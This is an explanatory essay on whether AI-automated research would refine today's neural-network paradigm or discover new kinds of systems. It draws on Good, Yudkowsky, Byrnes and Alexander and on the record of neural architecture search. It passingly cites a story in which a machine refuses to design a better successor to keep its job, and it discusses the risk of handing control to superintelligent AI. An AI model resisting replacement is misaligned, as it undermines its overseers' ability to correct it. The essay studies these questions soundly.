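# Whether AI-automated research would refine the current paradigm or discover new ones

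## What counts as refining a paradigm and what counts as leaving it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop the next AI systems by writing code, running experiments, reading the results and, at its fullest, deciding what to try. AI companies have begun to hand over much of this work, though people still choose most of the questions. It is unclear what kind of progress will result. The policy writer Dean Ball described two scenarios in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. In the first, a bystander watches a Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and another pass a few minutes later at 300, a difference that is hard to see from the street though huge to anyone inside the car. This represents automated research improving the familiar kind of AI system, only faster. In the second scenario, the second Bugatti can fly, which represents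 automated research producing a new kind of system.

Ball does not claim to know whether automated research will refine the current paradigm or discover a new one. He thinks that differing hunches about this explain many of the disagreements over how capable AI will soon be and how much regulation it needs. To show where each outcome might start, he imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research and engineering staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current approach and 200 investigate new ones. His estimate for the 800 starts from a figure given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put efficiency improvements at about 400% a year. Ten times as many researchers might raise that to 4,000%, which Ball finds unlikely. They might double it, or raise it only to 480% if humans had already found most of the available gains. He gives no number for the 200, because the result depends on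 how good their ideas are, how many untried directions remain and how many of those need new data from the physical world. In this example, both outcomes could happen at the same time in the same laboratory.

### How a present system comes about

A language model of today is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values, expresses the error of the network's output as a single number (the loss, L), and works out for each weight w whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

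w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. Repeating this over an enormous number of examples is gradient descent.

Most of these networks use the transformer design, which dates from 2017. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and in each layer a mechanism called attention blends information from other tokens into the network's representation of each one. In pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next token across a very large body of human writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces an answer, a checker or a learned judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the current paradigm in much the same terms in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They add that over the past year the later stages of training have started to use as much compute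 as pretraining, and even more, so the training recipe is already changing.

Recursive self-improvement is an older and broader idea than automated research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces it to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), agents, people, automated evaluators and data centres can form a self-improving loop together, without any single program rewriting its own code, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making more. An agent that only makes model training cheaper does not meet that condition. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) explains that such an agent improves a product but leaves the research process behind it no more efficient than before.

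*ReSI* (2026) reports a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates plain self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, where each version is better at optimizing the next. Most current work falls well short of recursive self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard of "better".

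These definitions don't specify how deep the changes go. A loop could run for years and improve only its data and settings. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero as a system that bootstrapped itself while its design stayed fixed. This DeepMind program reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. A human team could also invent a wholly different kind of system without a loop.

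### Two meanings of "paradigm"

The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He used it in so many ways that the philosopher Margaret Masterman criticized him, and he tried to clarify it in a postscript to the second edition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains the two main senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, an admired piece of work such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. It suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and it sets the standard for a good solution. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, values, and even metaphysics. Kuhn also called this the disciplinary matrix.

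Normal science is puzzle-solving with that matrix held fixed. A revolution changes the matrix, and on Kuhn's account it follows a crisis of confidence. The new science solves more puzzles overall, but it may fail to explain something that the old science explained. Philosophers call this Kuhn-loss.

In engineering, "paradigm" has a looser sense. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes a technological paradigm as a body of partly tacit knowledge, a shared view of how to do things, and a basic model of an artifact that practitioners modify and improve over time. Its example is the aeroplane, whose wing-load, take-off weight, speed and range advance along fairly regular paths. Breaks in those regularities tend to accompany radical changes in the underlying knowledge. The paper also stresses that learning is local, in that new techniques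 tend to be close to the ones already in use.

People who speak of AI paradigms mostly mean the engineering sense, which seems right because a language model is an artifact, not a theory. But Kuhn's sense also covers what gets lost when a paradigm changes, which the engineering sense leaves out. The definitions here combine the two. A *refinement* improves systems built on the current paradigm without changing their basic way of acquiring competence. A *paradigm jump* changes how a system acquires competence, so that much of what people knew about its predecessors no longer applies.

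Genewein and colleagues instead call a line of work an "evolution" of the paradigm if it has a large, active research community working with frontier-scale models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures. This distinction is useful for forecasting, but it classifies ideas partly by their popularity. A shift would become an evolution as soon as enough people took it up, even if the idea itself hadn't changed.

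### Four depths of change

A yes-or-no test is too coarse for most real cases, so it helps to grade changes by depth.

| Depth | What changes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings | Learning rate, batch size, mix of training data |
| 2 | One component | A new optimizer; mixture of experts |
| 3 | The architecture or the objective, within gradient-trained networks | Recurrent networks to transformers; reinforcement learning on chains of thought |
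| 4 | The way of producing competence | A system that learns without gradients |

Depths 1 to 3 are refinements, and a jump requires depth 4. Researchers who build automated systems already use part of this scale. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which presents a system that tries to beat published AI results automatically, separates "routine hyperparameter tuning" (depth 1) from architectural, algorithmic and workflow-level changes (depths 2 and 3).

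An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, for years the standard choice, also keeps running averages for every weight. The more recent Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across its directions. An engineer can swap one optimizer for another and keep the rest of the recipe, so the change is depth 2. Under a literal reading of Genewein and colleagues' phrase about novel optimization procedures, it would be a paradigm shift, which they surely did not intend.

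Mixture of experts is nearly as easy to classify. It replaces one large block of weights in a layer with many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The network can then hold a trillion parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. This changes the economics a lot but hardly changes how the network learns, so it counts as a refinement.

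The move from recurrent networks to transformers is harder to classify. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer processes all the positions of a training text in parallel. That made it practical to train on far more text, and much of what has happened in AI since 2017 depends on it. The move had revolutionary consequences, but its mechanism puts it at depth 3, because the prediction task and the gradients carried over intact. Genewein and colleagues count Mamba and S4 as evolutions of the current paradigm. These sequence architectures drop attention, and their compute grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. If dropping attention counts as an evolution, then for consistency adopting it should too.

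Reinforcement learning on chains of thought is the case people are most likely to disagree about. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, went through what Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls reasoning training, which consists of fine-tuning on reasoning traces followed by optimization with reinforcement learning. This keeps the network and the gradients but changes the source of the model's competence. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people have written, while reinforcement learning rewards any working that leads to a high score, even if no person ever reasoned that way. A strict reader of the definition could call that a jump. The better reason for depth 3 is that the reasoning starts from a pretrained network and would not work without it. Genewein and colleagues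 also seem to see it as a matter of degree. They include reinforcement-learning stages in the current paradigm, but list replacing pretraining with reinforcement learning as a possible shift.

A system that learns without gradients may or may not count as a jump. Suppose an automated search assembles a program out of symbolic rules, and the program acquires skills by rewriting those rules. This is a jump, because the program has no weights or loss curve, and most of what researchers know about language models would be useless for understanding it. Now suppose somebody finds the weights of an ordinary transformer by random mutation and selection instead of gradients. The change in training reaches depth 4, but this meets only half of the definition of a jump, because the product is still a transformer and the tools for probing transformers would still work on it.

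### How far back the common ancestor lies

Part of the disagreement over whether AI needs a new paradigm is really about which ancestor the speaker has in mind. Scott Alexander makes this point in an essay of May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. His target is the view that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across most cognitive work), so that AGI must be far off. He lists the landmark discoveries on the road to present models:

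- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the large language model
- 2022: chatbots tuned on human feedback
- 2024: chain of thought and extra computation at the time of answering

If the list is read as a family tree, all of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, but they share only a distant one with everything else that descends from the perceptron. Alexander then asks where AGI would branch off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of language models, expects the first AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models, so the branch would fall between 2010 and 2017. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely be a neural network, because the human brain is one. LeCun's "new paradigm" could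 therefore be a depth 3 change, while Marcus's probably reaches into depth 4. Both reject language models as the route to AGI, but they disagree about how much of present knowledge would still apply.

The forecast also depends on the choice of ancestor. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted t years should be expected to last about t more. His figures fit a formula in which the chance of waiting at least another x years is t/(t + x), so the wait has a 25% chance of ending within t/3 years and a 50% chance of ending within t years. The transformer is nine years old. By this formula, an equally large advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so an advance on that scale has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

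The formula's estimate depends heavily on which entry in the list is used. An advance the size of chain of thought, from 2024, would have a 25% chance of arriving within eight months, while one comparable to the multi-layer perceptron would need about twenty years for the same odds. None of these numbers deserves much weight, because the rule uses no information about AI and the list contains only six hand-picked dates. Alexander also notes that the growing number of researchers, eventually including AI systems, could bring advances sooner than the rule predicts. The exercise does show that the same history can reasonably be read to mean that a new paradigm is coming soon or that it is decades away.

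### Three senses of "unrecognizable"

People who expect a jump often say that the resulting systems would be unrecognizable. They may mean that such a system would be *built differently*, so that an engineer who opened it up would find few familiar parts. They may mean that it would be *unintelligible*, so that nobody could work out why it does what it does. Or they may mean that *present findings would not cover it*, so that the scaling trends, safety tests and analytical tools from earlier systems would no longer be reliable.

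How familiar a system's design is doesn't determine how well people understand it. Present language models have a familiar design, but their inner workings remain largely opaque even to the people who train them. A two-hundred-line program found by automated search might be built like nothing now in use and still be readable in an afternoon. Earlier findings can also stop holding without a jump to a new paradigm. For example, a forecast of o1's scores based only on its pretraining compute would have been too low, because the gain came from reasoning training, a depth 3 change.

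Ball's flying car example mixes several of these together. The car does something that no other car does. The humans at the wheel can tell the public what it did to make itself fly, while a bystander faces millions of words of explanation. No human wrote its specifications, but who designed it is a separate matter, since a learning-rate schedule is the same kind of thing whether a human or an AI system invents it.

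### Measuring the size of an improvement

Depth describes the kind of change, and researchers often measure its size with the *compute-equivalent gain*. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines this gain as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the new method's score at C. If a model scores 60% on a test, a new method raises the score to 70% with the same training compute, and the old method would have needed five times the compute to reach 70%, the gain is 5.

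The size of a gain has little to do with how deep a change produced it. One commenter on a discussion forum, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits the Muon optimizer with a gain of about 2, roughly what AdamW (a variant of Adam) had brought over plain gradient descent. That figure is unvetted, though not implausible. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model tuned on human feedback. That is roughly two thousand times Muon's gain, but the tuning was not a correspondingly deeper change, and it used only about 0.3% of the original training compute. The gain was also limited to following instructions. On many other language tasks, the tuning brought none. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and say that they do not have high confidence in any single estimate.

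Some changes can't be measured this way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists training on human feedback, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and adding images or sound among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Gains can also vary with scale. Davidson and colleagues observe that chain-of-thought prompting typically helps bigger models more, so the gain measured at one amount of training compute does not carry over to another.

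For a paradigm jump the difficulty is worse, because C′ exists only if the old method eventually reaches the new score. If the old method levels off first, the ratio has no finite value. At small scale, the ratio can instead understate the new approach's value. An approach that works well only with a great deal of compute may do worse than a well-tuned transformer in its first trials, giving it a gain below 1 at the only sizes researchers can afford to test.

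## The argument that self-improving AI would design unrecognizable successors

The expectation that intelligent machines would design machines of another kind is half a century older than the transformer. The argument usually starts from I. J. Good's account of the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

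This reasoning concerns how capable the later machines would be and leaves open how they would work. Good was more cautious about how they would work. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain a vast artificial neural network, learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and need to handle ordinary language very well. This is close to the current paradigm. He wrote only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design.

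Good's paper also mentions an unrecognizable machine, but in a lighter passage about a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could gradually "improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment", which is a change of hardware. In an earlier description of an intelligence explosion, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". AI companies have been building cheaper and larger systems since 2017, so an explosion of the kind Good described in 1962 could consist entirely of refinements.

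### Seed AI and new regions of design

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky linked self-improvement more directly to new kinds of design. He coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as an AGI that is the starting point for recursive self-improvement. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but the brains doing the work stay the same. A seed AI's self-improvement would be strong, because each gain would also improve the system that finds the next one.

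Yudkowsky then described four stages of self-improvement. At the first and lowest stage, an AI resembles an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. It applies a fixed set of routines and then can't improve further. At the second, it resembles a classical search program. It can find more improvements with more computing power, but each further step requires exponentially more of it, and the kinds of improvement it can find remain limited. At the third, the AI can identify many complex improvements at any time, but only its programmers can open up new regions of the design space. At the fourth, the AI's own improvements sometimes make it intelligent enough to open up such regions itself.

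An AI would have to reach the highest stage before it could make a paradigm jump on its own. Yudkowsky didn't expect self-improvement to get a weak system that far. He thought programmers would dominate the early stages, and he called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether AI systems could improve their own capabilities very quickly. In the next major statement of his view, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrows from economics. He treats intelligence as something that a system can invest to get more intelligence, and asks how large the return is.

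He illustrates the possibilities with a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is slightly above 1, the reaction grows steadily, as the world economy does. If k is far above 1, the pile explodes. An intelligence "fizzle" would follow if w units of mental work returned only log(w). Reinvesting that return would raise it only to log(w + log(w)). With w at one million and natural logarithms, the first return is about 13.8, and reinvesting it raises the figure by one part in a million.

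Yudkowsky himself expects large returns. But k measures only how fast capability grows. A run of refinements could keep it above 1, while a completely new design might bring one large gain and then no more. To get from rapid growth to unrecognizable successors, the argument needs further assumptions about which designs exist and who would find and use them. Neither Good nor Yudkowsky set these out as a list, but they come down to four premises:

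1. Much better designs exist, far from present ones.
2. More capable researchers can find them.
3. Those researchers, or their owners, have reason to adopt them.
4. Nothing outside research blocks adoption.

### Whether much better designs exist

Yudkowsky supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the human mind looks poorly engineered. Natural selection shaped it for hunting, gathering and outwitting other people, and humans now use it to write software. He takes cognitive psychology to show that people fall well short of optimal design in many respects, and he sees no known reason why building intelligence should become sharply harder just beyond the human level. This is a good argument that better minds are possible, but a weaker one that they would be far from present designs, since many of the advantages he lists for machines, such as faster serial processing and the ability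 to add hardware, need no new way of acquiring competence.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes the stronger claim that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that no amount of scaling or additional training will turn them into superintelligence. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and repeats a similar unit about 100 million times. The instructions for building it must fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change in the brain's design.

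Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that does what people do. Since nobody has, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. He guesses that it could be trained to human level and run on about one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. He thinks that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further work.

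The brain shows that a different learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, but how different is harder to say. The brain is also a network of neurons, and nobody knows how the cortex learns, so an artificial version might turn out to be a depth 3 change that still uses gradients or a depth 4 change that doesn't. The brain's existence also doesn't establish Byrnes's figures for compute and labour, which depend on his own reading of the neuroscience.

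The idea of a simple core also conflicts with Yudkowsky's 2002 account. He described intelligence as many specialized, interdependent subsystems, and blamed much of AI's failure on the search for a single essence. Both writers can support the first premise, but they disagree about what the better design would look like. If intelligence needs many interlocking parts, a new paradigm would probably take longer to build than Byrnes expects, even after somebody had the right general idea.

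Byrnes's critics mostly grant that a better paradigm may exist, but argue that it would arrive gradually. One of them observes that simple methods can take years to get working. Thirty pages might be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to turn the basic idea into present systems. The same critic expects that a weak version of any new paradigm would come before the strong one, and that engineers would combine it with language models, so its benefits would partly merge into existing trends.

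Byrnes doubts that such a mixture would work. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. If a person gained a brain module that made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation, she would probably learn less, because she would no longer stop to ask what they meant. His critic replies that imitation needn't be so crude. Language models trained on miscellaneous code get better at quite different tasks, and humans also learn from what other people do. An engineer would only need to find some way to use imitation data, whether or not the brain has one.

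The debate also depends on how the brain evolved. Evolution keeps a change only if it is useful right away, which suggests that the brain consists of many separately useful innovations. This supports the idea that people could copy the brain in useful stages, but doesn't prove it. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step, yet someone who copies the parts of a modern one in the wrong order may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. One late innovation could also account for most of the brain's value.

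Byrnes compares the system he expects to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to pass all humans. The critic estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman at Go would take 30 to 300 times as much compute, and adds that game-playing programs as a whole took years to pass through the human range.

These replies weaken Byrnes's timetable more than they weaken the first premise. They also bear on how recognizable the successors would be. If a new method first enters use as part of a language model, engineers will understand only parts of the system, but they will have some time to study the new part before the system relies mainly on it.

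### Whether more capable researchers could find them

Yudkowsky again uses natural selection to support the second premise. It produced human intelligence by mutation, recombination and selection, without foresight or any model of what a brain is. Given enough attempts, therefore, a designer doesn't need to be brilliant. But evolution made an enormous number of attempts, between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms by one rough estimate that Yudkowsky cites. Human engineers have made far fewer and still beaten evolution in some respects, for example by inventing wheels and rockets. They can also change several parts of a design at once, while evolution needs each step along the way to be useful. An AI system with more foresight than evolution and more attempts than human researchers might reach designs that neither has found.

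The premise depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky treats this as an open question. Mice would have trouble doing better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI system might likewise contribute next to nothing to its own design until it could do real computer science. He guessed that an intelligence explosion needs much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than a "fast parallel von Neumann", meaning an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann that works faster and on many things at once. This requires much less than Good's ultraintelligence, because a system could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else.

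He also considers what to infer from the fact that no AI design has set off an explosion so far. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has failed to occur in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. Suppose researchers have made 20 advances that might have started an explosion but did not. The chance that the next advance will start one is then about 4.5%, but the chance that at least one of the next 20 will is 20/41, or 49%. Past failures are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that any particular advance will start an explosion than to doubt that one ever will. Like Lindy's Law, the rule uses no information about AI. Its prediction concerns the speed of improvement, so a series of refinements could fulfill it.

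A common objection to the second premise is that if a much more powerful paradigm existed, someone would already have found it, because it would be so profitable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare in highly profitable technologies. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, less certainly, the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The long wait for a proof doesn't mean it must be complicated, since an elegant idea can also be hard to find.

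The suitcase and the baseball bat are weak comparisons, since few people were looking for those improvements and companies had not spent billions on the search. The chain reaction is a better comparison because it had to wait for advances in nuclear physics, and a new AI paradigm may likewise have to wait for understanding that nobody has yet. That answers the objection but makes the second premise harder to defend. If the missing piece is new science, extra researchers will help only if they can produce that science, and they might need experiments on brains or other evidence that running more code cannot provide.

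Byrnes doesn't expect language models to discover the next paradigm. He compares them to programming libraries and search engines, which are tools that help the people who make such discoveries. He thinks the discovery will probably come from researchers who publish experiments with toy models, and that AI systems will become excellent at AI research only after the new paradigm has arrived. His argument therefore supports the claim that a new paradigm is coming, but not that automated research will discover it. Some of his critics expect AI systems to produce new paradigms simply because they will do so much research.

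### Whether anyone would adopt them

Yudkowsky expects better designs to be adopted because a rational agent puts its resources where it expects the highest return, and it can look for opportunities that nobody knew about. If nine of ten untested designs are worse than the present one and the tenth is ten times better, the average hardly matters, because the agent will use only the tenth. Uncertainty about the design space therefore raises the expected gain from exploring it, if testing a bad design takes few resources.

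Testing a design at full scale is expensive for an AI company. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning additional resources into results efficiently. He thinks the leading laboratories won't need a new paradigm, or risk pursuing one, as long as language models keep turning scale into results. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the proposals they already have, until one works and progress resumes from where it left off.

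This is a serious difficulty for the third premise in the near term. A laboratory's automated researchers could find a promising alternative, and the laboratory could still use its compute on the next language model. But the incentive is only to delay a jump, and the delay could end abruptly. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and that they now have the computing capacity to scale a new method quickly. His argument also assumes that exploring is expensive. Automated research would make the labour cheap, but not the large training runs, so laboratories might investigate many more alternatives while still adopting few of them.

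An AI system that chose its own successor's design might be conservative too. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes evolutionary from revolutionary self-improvement and predicts that AI will prefer the evolutionary kind. A system might prefer small changes so that it can understand its successor well enough to trust it. Small changes can also add up. The paper suggests that a system could improve at around 30 sublevels, from hardware to the main algorithm, with diminishing returns at each but gains that might multiply across them. A 20% gain at each sublevel would multiply to a factor of about 240. A system with such gains available would have less reason to risk a change of paradigm.

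The fourth premise is that hardware, data and similar constraints would not hold back a better design. History gives some reason to doubt this. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* points out that AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 leap in image recognition, would have been "extremely recognizable" to Yann LeCun in 1989, because progress had depended more on computing infrastructure and software than on new ideas. If Byrnes is right about the single graphics card, most of that obstacle would disappear.

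### Jupiter brains and the first superhuman systems

Whether the argument succeeds depends on which successors it is about. In an online exchange between AI safety writers, for example, one argued that careful use of current methods, with a lot of experimentation, might bring the risk of handing control to superintelligent AI down to perhaps 25%. Another doubted this and asked whether "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers, would really run neural networks, do only calculations that gradient descent can work through, and think in strings of human language.

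The first participant agreed that literal Jupiter brains would very likely use something totally different from machine learning. He had meant that people might first reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up machine learning, most of it recognizable as deep learning. He thought new paradigms would probably appear before then, because AI systems would be doing so much research, but that they wouldn't be strictly necessary. The other participant thought reaching that point by scaling alone was very unlikely in practice, and he wasn't sure it would work even in principle. He accepted that someone could deliberately push today's methods that far and turn down every opportunity to change them.

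The argument is strong as a claim about the long run. It requires only that gradient-trained networks are not the best possible use of a planet's worth of matter, and that capable systems keep looking for something better over a long period. Both seem likely. But the argument doesn't show when the change would happen, and several generations of superhuman systems could be ordinary neural networks first. Good held a similar view. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a neural network and would not guess what principles later ones would use.

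The argument is much weaker as a claim about the first superhuman systems, because all four premises have to hold within a short time. AI systems built on the current paradigm would have to find a better one, and a laboratory would have to adopt it while its language models were still improving, using the hardware and data then available. If each premise had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. The combined chance could be well above that, because the premises aren't really independent. A design that brought enormous gains on existing hardware would overcome both a laboratory's reluctance and the practical obstacles.

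Byrnes expects the first superintelligent systems to be unfamiliar, but he expects humans to have found the design, so his prediction fits neither reading exactly. If he is right, the jump will come early, and automated AI research will have had little to do with it.

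## What neural architecture search found

Neural architecture search has partly tested one premise of the argument for unrecognizable successors, that better researchers would find better designs. From 2016 onwards, researchers at Google and elsewhere wrote programs that designed neural networks automatically, and a single experiment could try thousands of candidates. The programs could test far more designs than a human team, but had no understanding of what they were testing.

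### The search loop

Every neural architecture search program has a search space, a strategy and a way of scoring candidates. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) defines the search space as the set of all architectures that the algorithm may select. The strategy picks a candidate from that set, and the program estimates its quality, usually by training it briefly on a small dataset and measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. The strategy uses the score to choose the next candidates, and the loop continues until the compute budget runs out.

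Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small recurrent network, the controller, as their strategy. It described a convolutional network, the kind that slides small filters across an image, as a sequence of choices. For each layer it picked a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. The program built each network and trained it for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled photographs. The reward R came from the network's accuracy on held-out images, and the controller's weights θ moved in the direction

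(1/m) · Σ_k Σ_t ∇_θ log P(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1); θ) · (R_k − b)

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, a_t is the t-th choice in describing a network, R_k is the reward of network k, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Each update made the choices in a network more likely if its reward was above b and less likely if it was below.

The controller tried 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, reports that the search took two weeks and credits it with reviving the field. Each layer had 64 possible settings, so there were 64^15, or about 10^27, possible 15-layer networks before counting the connections between layers. But all of these were convolutional networks trained by gradient descent.

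The best network had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after the researchers added 40 filters to each layer by hand. A comparable human design had reached 3.74%, and a variant of that design with an additional technique had reached 3.46%.

Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at each word. On the Penn Treebank, a small body of English text, their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against a previous best of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is split between, so lower is better. They had given the search memory variables modelled on the LSTM, a human-designed cell from 1997, and the first steps of the winning cell looked much like an LSTM.

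### From whole networks to cells

The next projects narrowed the search. Zoph and Vasudevan (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, searched on CIFAR-10 for a cell, a small block of operations, and then stacked copies of it into a large network for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. According to *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (2025), the idea came from the best hand-made networks, which already repeated one structure, and copying this approach kept the search manageable. The resulting network, NASNet, beat the best human designs on ImageNet by 1.2 percentage points with 28% less computation. *SNAS* (2018) reports that the search took 1,800 GPU-days. Zoph and Vasudevan named the design of the search space, which was human work, as their key contribution.

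*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The program kept a population of networks, copied a good one with a random change, and discarded the oldest. A scaled-up version of the resulting network, AmoebaNet, set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9%, but at equal size AmoebaNet was about as accurate as other searched networks. *BNAS* (2020) collects error rates for versions small enough for a phone, and they differ little between search strategies: 25.5% for the best AmoebaNet, 26.0% for the best NASNet, and 26.7% for DARTS, which used a third strategy. The hand-designed MobileNet had an error rate of 29.4%.

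DARTS came from Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, who made the choice of architecture itself a matter for gradient descent. Instead of picking one operation at each point in the cell, their network computes all the candidates and mixes them:

output = Σ_i a_i · o_i(x)

Each o_i is a candidate operation, such as a convolution, and a_i is its share of the mixture. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) describes how the method alternates between adjusting the network's weights on the training data and adjusting the shares on the validation data. The researchers then keep the operations with the largest shares and retrain the network from scratch. This was orders of magnitude faster than the earlier searches. It was also narrower, since DARTS searches for only two types of cell. *D-DARTS* (2021) criticizes this restriction for limiting the diversity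 of the candidates.

Researchers also applied architecture search to transformers. An evolutionary search for translation models produced the Evolved Transformer. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes the search space as specifically designed to combine attention with convolution. The winning model used both and did better than attention alone. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000. The paper's own gradient-based search cost about $1,250 a run and gave slightly better results in three of four tests.

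*Primer* (2021) presents a search for a more efficient language model. Most of the gain came from two changes to the transformer that would fit in a few lines of code. The first squares the output of ReLU, a function inside each layer that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second adds a small convolution to the attention mechanism, which mixes each token's representation with those of its neighbours.

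### Random search and the training recipe

By 2019 some researchers doubted that the search itself had contributed much. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that earlier comparisons had tried very few random architectures. ENAS, a leading method, had been compared with only one, and DARTS with eight on the Penn Treebank. Li and Talwalkar ran a random search over more than 300, stopping the weak ones early, with about as much compute as DARTS had used. It reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 published for ENAS. A second version, in which random candidates shared one set of weights, reached 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 of DARTS. That margin means little, because a repeat with different random seeds gave 56.5. None of the 12 search papers they checked from leading conferences supplied everything needed to reproduce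 its results exactly.

A more damaging result, which they mention only briefly, is that an ordinary LSTM with better regularization (techniques that keep a network from memorizing its data) beat Zoph and Le's cell on Penn Treebank, scoring 57.3 against 64.0 at a similar size (lower is better). With a modified output layer, the LSTM scored 54.4, better than any searched cell in their comparison. The searched cells might have gained from the same output layer. Still, researchers got better results by improving the training of the LSTM, a 1997 design, than the original search got by replacing it.

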